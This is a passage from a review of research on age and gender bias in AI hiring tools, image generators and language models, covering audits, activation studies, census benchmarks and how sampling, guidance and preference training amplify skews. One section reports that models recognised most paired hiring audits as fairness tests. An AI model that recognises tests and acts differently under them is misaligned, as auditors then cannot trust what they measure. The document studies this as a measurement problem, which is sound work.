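A study by Alysia Blackham, a professor at the University of Melbourne, seems to contradict this one. *Concern grows over AI ageism in recruitment* (Bardsley, June 2026) reported that Blackham's study found AI reluctant to recommend people over 45 for jobs, but the study covered only ChatGPT. Blackham posed as an employer in the technology industry who wanted workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas", and asked what age group to hire (*Over 45 and looking for a job?*, Blackham, 2026).

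When Blackham tested ChatGPT, it suggested people aged 21 to 30 and also mentioned those aged 30 to 45, but no one older. It then offered to write a job advertisement, which used phrases such as "fail fast" and "a fresh perspective". Blackham thinks such wording would discourage older people from applying. When she repeated the test some months later, ChatGPT suggested "30s–50s".

| | BiasLab | Blackham's study |
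|---|---|---|
| What the researchers asked | Whether the model agreed with a general statement about age | What age group an employer should hire |
| Clues about the job | None | Technology industry, "enthusiasm and new ideas" |
| Models | Ten | ChatGPT |
| Repetition | 720 answers per model | A few targeted questions |
| Result | Nine of ten leaned towards older workers, mostly slightly | First answer stopped at 45, later one at the 50s |

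The two results are compatible because a model can reject a blunt statement that young workers are better and still suggest young people when a question hints at a stereotype about them. Blackham's question contained such a hint, and it invited ChatGPT to name an age group, although ChatGPT could have advised against choosing by age. Employers may well ask questions like hers, so the answer matters, but a few conversations cannot show how often ChatGPT would give it. BiasLab repeats its tests enough to measure frequency, but it asks models to agree or disagree with sentences about older workers, which few employers do.

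Tests that use job applications are closer to real hiring, and they don't show a consistent preference either. Cruz and colleagues found that the direction of the preference depended on the type of job. ChatGPT's higher scores for older applicants may have reflected their longer careers.

There is better evidence that models are less careful about age than about gender. Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026), in *Double standards of generative AI chatbots*, interviewed five popular chatbots about people who use digital technology, looking for ageist and sexist stereotypes. In *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias* (2026), they write that chatbots are visibly cautious about gender, but this caution often fades when the subject is older age.

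The BiasLab figures support them. That study also tested the statement that male managers tend to be more effective than female ones. All ten models rejected it more firmly (average score about −1.5) than the statement that younger workers are better (about −1.0). If post-training examples discuss ageism less often than sexism, that would explain the difference, but neither study examined training data.

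### Associations behind even answers

Post-training might also teach a model to avoid biased answers without removing the associations behind them. The model could then pass an audit and still show the bias in situations its training did not cover.

Bai and colleagues tested for this in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, published in PNAS in 2025. They used word association tests, which psychologists developed to detect attitudes that people do not report. In such a test, a researcher might give a model a male name, a female name, and a list of words about careers and family life, and ask it to match each word with a name. A model that rejects the statement "women belong at home" might still match most of the family words with the woman's name.

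This method relies on the model's answers, though to an indirect question. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked at the calculations inside the model. As a language model reads a text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for sentences in which someone sounds like an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for sentences in which someone sounds like a beginner. Subtracting one average from the other gave them a direction for expertise:

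$$\mathbf{e} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{expert}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{novice}} \qquad E = \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{e}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert}$$

Here **h** stands for the activations for a new text, bars mark averages, and *E* measures how far **h** lies in the expert direction. A higher *E* should mean that the model represents the person as more competent.

The researchers checked this by changing the activations directly. In a hiring test with 111 résumés for an IT job, Llama 3 8B accepted 95.3% of candidates. When they pushed its activations away from expertise, the figure fell to 41.2%. The same change reduced the rate from 78.4% to 52.7% in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The expertise direction therefore affects hiring decisions, although the link is less straightforward in Llama, where rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones.

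Fuentes and Mueller then changed the names on the résumés to signal gender and race. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups, but the internal scores did, so a paired audit would have missed the difference.

The evidence for gender is weaker than the general conclusion suggests. In another part of the study, where users mentioned who they were while asking about their careers, women and men did not differ significantly in overall expertise scores, though gaps appeared in some occupations. The three models are also small and old. An internal difference that changes no decision harms nobody directly, and the researchers showed only that this one could affect decisions if someone altered the activations.

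Wang and colleagues also looked inside models, and their result suggests that post-training does more than hide a bias. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, they changed a candidate's stated gender from male to female and measured how far this pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. Post-training increased the push towards the woman, mostly in the later stages of the calculation. The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. A model might represent a woman as less expert and still be more likely to choose her.

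### Older women

In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. None of the audits that found a preference for women tests how models treat older women, who belong to two of those groups. Gao and colleagues gave the two applicants in each pair the same age, and Wang, An and Rozado did not study age. BiasLab asked about older workers without mentioning gender, and Guey and colleagues say that further work should separate older men from older women.

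Results for women and for older people can't simply be added together to fill this gap. Suppose a model gave equally qualified applicants these average scores:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| Older | 74 | 70 | 72 |
| **Average** | **72** | **72** | |

ChatGPT's scores for its own résumés favoured women among young applicants and men among older ones. In a hypothetical example with a similar pattern, separate audits of gender and age would find no gap, even though older women score four points less than older men.

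Records from real applicants show why age and gender need to be considered together. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found that applicants aged 46 to 55 were more likely to be shortlisted than any other age group. But that group also had the widest gender gap, with 10.4% of women shortlisted compared with 13.3% of men. Women's rate was therefore 78% of men's, compared with 94% among applicants aged 16 to 25. The applicants had different qualifications, so the gap could partly reflect their work histories, and age groups differed less in hiring than in shortlisting.

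## Which reality to measure against, and how far to trust the measurements

To show that the internet distorts women's ages, researchers need their real ages, but nobody publishes a full set for individual occupations. Guilbeault and colleagues describe occupation-level data with both age and gender as "unavailable", so they made two coarser comparisons. Neither rules out the possibility that the pictures are right about some jobs.

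### What the census comparisons cover

Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their Google categories to official occupations. They grouped the occupations into five broad industries because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes median ages for women and men at that level. They then compared the pictures with the bureau's figures for 2019 to 2023.

In Google Images, men looked older than women in all five industries. In the workforce, women were older in sales, services and production in every one of those years, and in natural resources and construction in two of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people by occupation, age, and sex* shows much the same for 2025. Interpolating within its age bands gives these medians:

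| Type of job | Men | Women | Older group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and professional | 44.0 | 42.6 | Men, by 1.4 years |
| Service | 37.6 | 38.7 | Women, by 1.1 years |
| Sales and office | 40.3 | 42.1 | Women, by 1.8 years |
| Natural resources, construction and maintenance | 41.2 | 40.3 | Men, by 0.9 years |
| Production and transport | 41.8 | 42.2 | Women, by 0.4 years |

(The construction figure for women is rough, because they hold so few of these jobs that rounding in the published percentages matters.)

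This reversal in sales, services and production is the best part of the comparison, and the accompanying correlation is less useful. Across industries, the age gaps in the pictures and in the workforce correlate at 0.13, with a confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.15. An interval that narrow requires several thousand data points, but there are only 50 census figures, one for each combination of five industries, two genders and five years. The calculation probably counts the same figures again for each occupation, which would make the result look far more precise than it is.

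The other comparison uses single occupations, but it relates an occupation's share of women to the median age of all its workers. Guilbeault and colleagues found no significant relationship in any year from 2011 to 2023, with correlations of −0.02 in 2012 and −0.05 in 2023. So women do not cluster in occupations with younger workers, but this comparison doesn't measure whether women are younger than men within the same occupation.

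An invented example shows the difference. One occupation has 20 women with an average age of 40 and 80 men with an average age of 45. Another has 80 women averaging 43 and 20 men averaging 48. The overall average age is 44 in both, so it doesn't vary with the share of women, even though women are on average five years younger than men in each occupation.

However, the two results are stronger evidence together than separately. In the example, all 100 women average 42.4 years and all 100 men 45.6, so the gap inside the occupations also appears in the total. The real workforce has almost no total gap. Women could still be younger than men in nearly every occupation if they were concentrated in occupations with older workers, but the correlations show no sign of that. This isn't conclusive, because the correlations give small and large occupations equal weight. The general claim therefore still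 holds, but the census comparisons can't rule out real gaps in particular professions.

### Professions that women entered recently

Some of those gaps are large. *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (Young, Pei and colleagues, 2025) counted nearly 1.1 million doctors from state medical board records. The men averaged 54.2 years old and the women 47.9. Women's share of licensed doctors rose from 30% in 2010 to 39% in 2024, and the newcomers are young. By the study's counts, women are about 49% of doctors under 40 but only 25% of those aged 60 or over. Some older doctors may keep a licence without practising, which would widen the measured gap a little.

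Law has the same history. The Census Bureau's *More Than 1 in 3 Lawyers Are Women* (2018) reports that women lawyers were 42 years old on average and men were 50. Women made up less than 4% of lawyers in 1960 and 38% by the time of that analysis, and about half of lawyers aged 25 to 34. The age gap may have narrowed since then, but women are still entering the profession. 2Civility's *US Lawyer Population Grows for First Time Since 2020* reports that men's share of lawyers fell from 65% in 2015 to 58% in 2025.

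So a page of pictures in which the female doctors look younger than the male ones may be accurate. The gap among real doctors is between 0.2 and 0.3 of one of the coders' age bands, although sorting real doctors into those bands takes some guesswork. Searches that named a gender, such as "female doctor", showed about the same gap, averaging 0.29 of a band across 2,960 categories.

Few jobs are like medicine. Doctors and lawyers together number roughly two million in a workforce of 163 million. The objection holds for doctors and lawyers, and perhaps for other professions with a similar history, but it can't explain a gap in the pictures across thousands of categories that include neighbours and cooks.

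It weakens the claim about status more. Walsh reports that the distortion was "most stark for high-status, high-earning occupations". Law and medicine are such occupations, and management and professional work is the only large job category in which men are clearly older than women. The correlation between an occupation's earnings and the age gap in its pictures was only 0.11, and a real age gap in well-paid professions could produce some or all of it. Guilbeault and colleagues applied many statistical controls, but they could not control for the real age gap in each occupation, which matters most here, because they lacked ages by gender at that level.

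Part of the 1.6-year age gap in ChatGPT's résumés may be realistic. The whole gap is a distortion only if the right gap is zero. The 54 occupations in that test were mostly professional, and included cardiologist and chief executive. In the bureau's 2025 figures, men are older by about half a year in professional jobs and by nearly two years in management, business and financial ones.

#### A test that researchers could run

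The missing data exist, though not as a ready-made table. The Census Bureau took its figures on lawyers from the American Community Survey, which records age, sex and occupation for each person, and it releases anonymised individual records from the survey. A researcher could sort the real workers in each occupation into the coders' seven bands and calculate

$$\text{excess}_o = (P_{m,o} - P_{w,o}) - (R_{m,o} - R_{w,o})$$

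Here *P* is the average age band of the men (*m*) or women (*w*) in pictures of occupation *o*, and *R* is the average for real men or women in that occupation. If the gap were 0.29 in pictures of doctors and 0.25 among real doctors, the excess would be only 0.04. In an occupation where the real women are older than the real men, the excess would be larger than the gap in the pictures.

The test seems worth trying despite some problems with the data. Results would be noisy for rare jobs such as harpist, where a survey reaches few women or men, and official occupation categories are broader than the terms used in Google searches. *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* (Alexander, Davern and Stevenson, 2010) reported errors in the two variables the test needs, so anyone running it should first check the totals against published tables.

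### Workforce shares or equal shares

Even with perfect data, researchers would still have to choose a standard. Women are about 20% of US software developers. If an image generator drew developers as women 35% of the time, that share would be 15 percentage points too high compared with the workforce and 15 points too low compared with an even split. Seshadri and colleagues' formula for amplification starts from an even split, while Gupta and Brown subtract the share in the workforce, so the same change in a model's output could count as an improvement by one measure and a deterioration by the other.

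The right comparison depends on the claim. Someone who says that pictures misrepresent who does a job is making a factual claim, which should be checked against the workforce. Someone who wants a search for "engineer" to show girls that the job is open to them is saying what pictures ought to do, and employment statistics can't prove or refute that. A decision about an individual applicant should not depend on the figures for either the pictures or the workforce.

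Using "the workforce" as the benchmark also requires choosing which workers to count. An image generator that showed women as 45% of doctors would overstate their share of all licensed doctors but understate their share of those under 40. Pictures of a hospital's new recruits and of its department heads could differ greatly and both be accurate.

Many of the results so far don't depend on which standard is used. Women were 24% of the people in Gupta and Brown's generated pictures, across occupations where they hold about half the jobs, so the pictures match neither equal representation nor the real workforce. Gemini's output also fails both standards when it makes 85% of software developers women. The choice matters less for age than for gender, because women and men in the real workforce have almost the same average age. The two standards do differ in professions such as medicine, where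 showing women and men as the same age would misstate the real age gap by about six years.

Nearly all these benchmarks are American. One outside expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) notes that the census figures and the volunteers in the study by Guilbeault and colleagues came from the United States. The researchers repeated their searches from other countries and found the same gap, but without local workforce figures they could not show that the gap misrepresented those countries.

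### True ages and apparent ages

The ages in the celebrity photographs are accurate, so any distortion in those collections comes from who became famous and whose pictures people took and posted. Guilbeault partly blames hiring in entertainment, but he told Mother Jones' *It's True* (2025) that these are also the most visited pages, where "the influence and attention is biased towards older men".

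Both points seem right, but they support different conclusions. The photographs may accurately represent working actors, so they are poor evidence that the internet misrepresents an occupation. They are still skewed compared with the population, whatever the cause, and millions of people look at them and developers use them for training.

The number of photographs also makes the evidence look larger than it is. The celebrity collection from Google has about 150,000 pictures of some 1,800 people whose gender the researchers could identify, an average of more than 80 each. Eighty photographs of one actor carry much less information about women and men in general than one photograph each of 80 actors. The gaps of 3 to 6.5 years are large enough that their direction is hardly in doubt, but the tiny error margins are doubtful because they make the gaps look more precisely measured than they are.

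Ages in the other collections are estimates from appearance, which beauty filters can change. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cites work in which such filters made faces look 5.87 years younger on average. In the UTK collection of faces from across the web, women looked 5.12 years younger than men. At 5.87 years per filtered face, filters alone could explain that gap if 87% of the women's pictures were filtered and none of the men's were. Filters and make-up may account for part of such a gap, but it's hard to believe they account for most of it.

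### Age and rank in text

The text results have a different weakness, which is the choice of terms for the two ends of the age scale. For models that give each word a single fixed embedding, such as Word2Vec and GloVe, the young end is "child", "teenager" and "adolescent", and the old end is "adult", "senior" and "elder". "Senior" can mean rank, as noted earlier, and an elder can be an office-holder in a church or a tribe. Because "adult" is at the old end, the scale may separate children from adults better than it separates 30-year-olds from 60-year-olds, though the latter distinction is the one that matters at work. These objections come from reading the word lists, not from any published critique. They apply less directly to GPT-2 Large, where the researchers built the scale from matched sentences that differ only in the age term. Those sentences have the same problem only if their age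 terms also suggest rank or childhood.

Suppose they do suggest rank. How much of GPT-2 Large's correlation of 0.87 between gender and age scores could it explain? If a researcher also scored each category for rank, the correlation left over after removing rank would be

$$r_{ag\cdot k} = \frac{r_{ag} - r_{ak}\,r_{gk}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ak}^2)(1-r_{gk}^2)}}$$

where *a*, *g* and *k* stand for age, gender and rank. If rank correlated at 0.7 with both of the other scores, 0.75 would remain. If it correlated at 0.9 with both, only 0.32 would. Rank would therefore have to be almost the same thing as both age and maleness in the model to explain most of the result. That is possible, since "chairman of the board" is high on all three, but nobody has shown it, and rank is not among the controls that Guilbeault and colleagues list.

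The text scores help to predict the real ages of women and men in census data, so the scale probably reflects age at least partly. The safest reading is that text links women with youth and perhaps also with low rank, but the method cannot separate the two. Only the link with youth is a distortion of age, though either could hurt an applicant.

### Ten tests of the same ten models

Another problem with auditing finished models is that two tests of gender bias may give conflicting results for the same model. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. They used 268 questions covering 40 occupations and asked each question three times.

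Eight tests found gender bias. The other two, which ask about stereotypes directly, found almost none, because the models nearly always answered "unknown" or "equal". The eight then disagreed about which models were worst. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here *m* is the number of tests, *n* is the number of models, and *S* measures how widely the models' total ranks spread around their average. *W* is 1 when every test ranks the models in the same order. It was 0.07, while random orderings give 0.12 on average. One of the eight tests was BiasLab, which the same team developed, but leaving it out made no difference. There were too few models to rule out weak agreement, but enough to rule out strong agreement.

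The tests also disagreed about direction, and here there was a pattern.

| Test | What the model has to do | Average lean |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe a person freely | 0.57 towards the male stereotype |
| WinoBias | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 towards the male stereotype |
| OpinionQA | Answer an opinion survey about work | 0.19 towards the male stereotype |
| Hiring | Choose one of two equal candidates | 0.37 towards women |
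| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with opposite statements | 0.38 towards women |

This partly explains why researchers disagree so much about what models do. Those who ask a model to invent workers tend to find stereotypes, while those who make it choose between applicants tend to find a preference for women. Both findings can be true of the same model, so a claim such as "newer models favour women" is reliable only if it specifies the task.

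Noise partly explains why the tests disagree. The hiring test had 12 questions, and Guey and colleagues estimate that it would need about 38 to rank such similar models reliably, while BiasLab would need about 1,000 instead of 32. That criticism doesn't apply to an audit as large as Gao and colleagues', which used 48,048 pairs. But noise does not seem to be the whole explanation. When Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, which differ more from one another, several of the tests became more internally consistent but still did not agree with each other, which suggests that they measure different things. The evidence is incomplete, because this check left out the two most reliable tests, and the team rebuilt all ten tests from their published designs instead of running the original code.

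#### Models that refuse to choose by age

Guey and colleagues repeated eight of the tests for age, with 124 questions. When forced to choose between a younger and an older candidate, the models that answered tended to pick the younger, but in BiasLab they leaned towards older workers. The split between free writing and forced choice that appeared for gender therefore did not hold for age, and even one set of models does not lean consistently one way on age.

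GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 never chose between candidates of different ages. They gave answers such as "I can't choose based on age", or avoided naming a candidate. Claude also refused to choose between a man and a woman, but GPT-5.2 did choose, usually the woman. Both models would choose between a candidate from an elite background and a working-class one.

Refusing is arguably the right response, but it removes the model from the results. The average for the hiring test on age therefore covers only models that chose by age, and overstates the whole group's tendency to do so. Counting a refusal as zero bias could understate bias, since the model may well have a preference that its refusal hides. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals as a separate outcome, which is simple and would make later audits easier to compare.

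For age, the tests seemed to rank the models similarly (*W* of 0.32, with a 1.2% probability of arising by chance), but only seven models had a usable score on every test, and the agreement was no longer significant without two tests on which the models barely differed.

### Order, wording and recognition

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of a question could by itself produce an apparent bias. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five models. They changed applicants' names to signal race and gender but did not vary age.

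The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons, including those between women and men, showed a gap that survived correction for the number of tests, and rewording the instructions did not change the results. Being first on the list, however, gave an advantage of 0.094 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender. The estimates are too uncertain to show that order matters more than race or gender, only that it matters about as much. Rozado similarly found that models chose the first CV more often than they chose the woman's.

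An order effect does not invalidate an audit that rotates the candidates, because each group is listed first equally often. But a single ranking from an employer's software may depend on the order in which the files arrived, and auditors who don't rotate the candidates could mistake this order effect for bias.

The researchers nearly made a worse mistake themselves. One rewording seemed at first to lower Black applicants' ratings by about a third of a standard deviation relative to White applicants', but their schedule had paired more of the weaker applications with Black names in that part of the test. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference fell to almost nothing. Other audits rarely report a check like this, and without one, a gap of a percentage point or two deserves some suspicion.

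Paired audits pose another difficulty. When the models ranked four copies of one application under different names, they always tied them, and when asked afterwards, they described the request as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also tied every set in which only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. The instructions allowed ties and the applicants really were equal, so a tie between identical applications doesn't prove fairness.

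Vohra and Ravikiran also built disguised sets, in which the applications varied in quality and the names rotated among them. The models described only 2% of these as bias tests, and still showed no reliable gap. This result is better evidence of equal treatment than a tie, at least for five recent models with names as the only cue. It also doesn't contradict the audits that forced a choice and found a preference for women, since a model that may declare a tie doesn't have to choose between equal candidates.

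## How a model can exaggerate a skew in its training data

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its data, so if the output is more skewed than the data, something else must have added the difference. The best-supported candidates are the rule that turns probabilities into answers and the guidance setting in image generators, because researchers have changed both without changing the model. Those experiments measured gender, and the argument that the same thing happens with age still rests mostly on arithmetic.

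### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a formula that later work has built on. They trained models to recognise activities and objects in photographs, along with the gender of the person. If *c*(*o*, *g*) is the number of pictures in which an activity or object *o* appears with a person of gender *g*, the bias score is that gender's share:

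$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

Amplification is the average rise in this score, counting only the pairs in which a gender already has more than an even share:

$$A = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\,b^*(o,g)>1/|G|}\left[\tilde{b}(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

Here *b*\* comes from the training pictures, *b̃* comes from the model's labels for new pictures, |*O*| is the number of activities or objects, and |*G*| is the number of genders (two). Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the model's labels, so the amplification was 18 percentage points. The average amplification was 5.0 points for activities and 3.6 for objects, but 7.2 and 8.1 points respectively where one gender had more than 70% of the training pictures. For a single occupation whose skew keeps its direction, this formula gives the same result as the one Seshadri and colleagues used.

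Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found two serious faults in the formula. One is that it treats an even split between men and women as neutral, even when a collection contains far more men. In COCO, one of the two collections that Zhao's team used, men outnumber women by about 2.5 to 1. Men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the formula classes ovens as male. But men were about 71% of the people overall, so ovens are actually associated with women. The model reduced men's share of the oven pictures by ten percentage points, which strengthened the real association, but the formula counted this as a reduction in bias.

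The formula also mixes up two kinds of error. A model might report a keyboard because the person is a man, or report a man because there is a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky's directional version measures these separately:

$$A_{\rightarrow} = \frac{1}{|G||O|}\sum_{g,o}\left[y_{go}\,\Delta_{go} + (1-y_{go})(-\Delta_{go})\right]$$

The switch *y* is 1 if gender *g* and object *o* occur together more often than chance would predict, and 0 otherwise. To test whether gender affects the object label, Δ is P(*ô* | *g*) − P(*o* | *g*), where the hat marks the model's prediction. To test whether the object affects the predicted gender, Δ is P(*ĝ* | *o*) − P(*g* | *o*). For keyboards, the model exaggerated the skew in the second test. Men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards, but the model labelled 78% of those people as men. In the first test, it reported keyboards too rarely in pictures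 of men.

A small invented example applies both formulas to age. A collection has 100 women, 60 of them labelled young, and 100 men, 40 of them labelled young. A classifier then labels 70 of the women and 35 of the men as young. For women, *y* is 1 and Δ is 0.10. For men, *y* is 0 and Δ is −0.05, which the formula turns into +0.05. So

$$A_{\rightarrow} = \frac{0.10 + 0.05}{2} = 0.075$$

or 7.5 points. By the 2017 formula, women's share of the people labelled young rises from 60% to 70/105, or 66.7%, an amplification of 6.7 points.

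Wang and Russakovsky ran a test much like this on celebrity photographs in which women more often carry the label "young". They trained three types of classifier five times each, but amplification varied too much between runs for them to rank the types. Changing the ratio of typical pictures (young women and older men) to untypical ones did make a measurable difference to amplification. This test combines age with gender, but it concerns labels for real photographs, not invented people.

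The formula's result also depends on the benchmark. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of the language model BERT fill in pronouns for people in various occupations. Amplification was 0.137 relative to an even split between "he" and "she", −0.125 relative to US labour statistics, and 0.037 (with a margin of error of 0.031) relative to Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training data. Only the Wikipedia figure compares the model with data it was trained on, and that comparison is rough because the researchers counted gendered words near each occupation without checking whom they referred to.

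### Choosing the likeliest answer

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a separate rule then picks one. Suppose the next word in a story about an accountant has a 60% chance of being "she" and a 40% chance of being "he", as in the training text. If the program always picks the most likely word, a method called greedy decoding, every accountant is a woman. The split has gone from 60/40 to 100/0 even though the model learned the right proportions.

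If 60% of a group is one gender, always guessing that gender is correct 60% of the time, while guessing each gender in proportion is correct only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always guessing the majority is therefore better for predicting individuals, but it portrays the whole group as one gender. *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations* (2024) reports this trade-off in a model that predicted people's preferences. Greedy decoding gave the smallest errors for individuals, while more random choices matched the population better.

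Most chatbots use something between greedy decoding and exact sampling. The setting that controls this is the temperature, *T*, which changes each probability *p* to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results, so the 60% becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%.

| Temperature | Majority share, from 60/40 | Majority share, from 90/10 |
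|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% |

Many programs also discard unlikely words. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a limit such as 0.9, and drops the rest. With a 92/8 split between two words, the first passes the limit alone, so the program never picks the second.

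These settings also affect audits. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided greedy decoding because it would have reduced the range of answers to one, and instead used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p limit of 0.9. This compromise is sensible, but it still makes the output somewhat more lopsided than the model's own probabilities, as the table shows.

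#### Experiments that change only the choice

The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. A classifier that reports "man" whenever the probability exceeds 50% is choosing the most likely answer. Zhao's COCO model did this and reported men in 75.6% of cases, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky changed only the cut-off, moving it until the share of men matched the data, and amplification by the 2017 formula fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The cut-off must therefore have caused nearly all of the average amplification. The model may still have exaggerated the skew for individual objects. Most objects in COCO appear mainly with men, so the average largely reflects how often the model reports a man.

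In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested story writing. With Qwen2.5, which writes one word after another, switching from a temperature of 1 to greedy decoding raised women's share of the main characters only from 78.6% to 81.7%. But the split within each prompt became 100/0, because greedy decoding produces the same story every time for the same prompt. The average barely moved because some prompts always produced a woman as the main character and others always produced a man, so an audit that reports only the average would miss the change.

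Their main experiment used diffusion language models, which start with a passage of blanks and fill them in over several steps. The researchers read each model's probabilities by running it once on the blank passage, and confirmed that these closely matched the results of slow, exact sampling. One such model, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability that the main character in a story about a manager would be a woman. In the stories it generated with its default settings, only 21% of the managers were women.

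LLaDA's default rule draws a word for every blank, keeps the draws with the highest probabilities and redraws the rest, so an unlikely pronoun is often discarded. The researchers estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier gender by 2.3, enough to turn a 40% share into 22%. For managers, this effect alone would have produced even more women. But filling in the most probable words first had the opposite effect, because it created a context that leaned male before any pronoun appeared.

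To check this second effect, they took stories that the model had begun in different orders and finished them all in the same random order. Where the model's probabilities were balanced, men were the main characters in 69% of the stories it had begun by filling in the words it was most confident about, but in 49% of those it had begun in random order. Generating text faster also increased the skew. Under the default rule, men's share rose from 55% when the model filled in one token (a word or part of a word) per step to 80% when it filled in four.

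The experiment leaves little doubt that a sampling rule can amplify or even reverse a gender skew. The effect of filling order doesn't apply to chatbots that write from left to right, because they have no blanks to choose between.

None of these sampling tests measured age, where choosing the most likely answer could exaggerate the skew more. The most common ages in the IMDb photographs (in the twenties for women, 40 for men) are further apart than the average ages, which differ by 6.5 years, so a program that always chose the most likely age would produce a gap of more than ten years. To test this, researchers could ask one model for the ages of male and female workers thousands of times, at a temperature of 1 and at several lower ones, and see whether the gap widens as the temperature falls.

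### Guidance in image generators

Image generators that turn noise into a picture have a setting of their own, the guidance scale *w*. At each step, the model predicts the noise to remove twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

If *w* is 1, the program uses the prediction for the prompt. A higher value pushes the picture towards features that distinguish pictures matching the prompt from other pictures. The resulting pictures usually look better and fit the prompt more closely, but they vary less.

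A simplified version of the mathematics shows what this can do to gender. If the odds of a man to a woman are *R*₀ without a prompt and *R*₁ with one, guidance aims for odds of

$$R_w = R_0\left(\frac{R_1}{R_0}\right)^{w}$$

Suppose the model draws equal numbers of men and women when it has no prompt, and 60% men when the prompt is "engineer". At a guidance scale of 4, the odds of drawing a man for "engineer" become 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, so 84% of the engineers are men.

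The formula can also produce a majority of men when neither prediction has one. Suppose the model draws 60% women without a prompt and an even split for "accountant". The prompt raises the share of men from 40% to 50%, and guidance exaggerates that increase. At a scale of 4, 77% of the accountants are men. Real generators follow this formula only loosely, but there is evidence that something like this happens.

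In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of people in different occupations at five guidance scales. They compared the lowest and highest scales for 100 combinations of occupation and prompt wording.

| Generator | Majority in the US workforce | Combinations in which guidance raised the majority's share | Average rise in those combinations |
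|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Men | 75.0% | 8.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Women | 70.8% | 5.2 points |
| FLUX.2 | Men | 96.2% | 18.2 points |
| FLUX.2 | Women | 39.6% | 13.1 points |

For FLUX.2, stronger guidance therefore tended to make mostly female occupations less female. According to the researchers' fitted curve, stronger guidance shifted an occupation towards men unless women made up at least about 63% of its images at the lowest scale. Kim and colleagues traced this to the model's prediction without a prompt, which leaned female. When they shifted that prediction towards men, the threshold fell to 50%. This effect may partly explain why Stable Diffusion drew so many men in Gupta and Brown's tests, even for jobs that women mostly hold.

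So guidance changes the gender mix independently of the model's training. Whether this is amplification depends on how closely the unguided pictures match the training data. Kim and colleagues assume they match but don't measure it. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) helps fill this gap because its tests included handwritten digits with a built-in skew of known strength. Some sampling settings amplified the skew and others reduced it.

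An audit at one guidance scale can mislead. Testing many scales is slow because the model must generate a new picture from scratch for each combination of prompt, scale and starting noise (*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2026).

Kim and colleagues tested gender and race but not age. Guidance could plausibly widen an age gap as well. If youth is one of the features that distinguish pictures of women in the training data, guidance on the prompt "a woman working as a lawyer" would push the image towards youth along with the other distinguishing features. Researchers could test this by regenerating Chakraborty and colleagues' matched pictures of men and women at several guidance scales and measuring whether the age gap grows.

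### Narrowing through preference training

Hiring audits suggest that post-training can change which gender a model favours. It could also narrow the range of answers, whichever way they lean. Preference training, including direct preference optimisation, usually aims to raise a reward for answers that people prefer while keeping the model close to its earlier self. The ideal result gives an answer *a* the probability

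$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the probability before this training, *r* is the reward and β sets how strongly the training holds the model in place. If profiles of women and men earn the same reward, a 60/40 split stays at 60/40. But if the majority's profiles earn just 0.1 more and β is also 0.1, their odds rise by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, and the split becomes 80/20.

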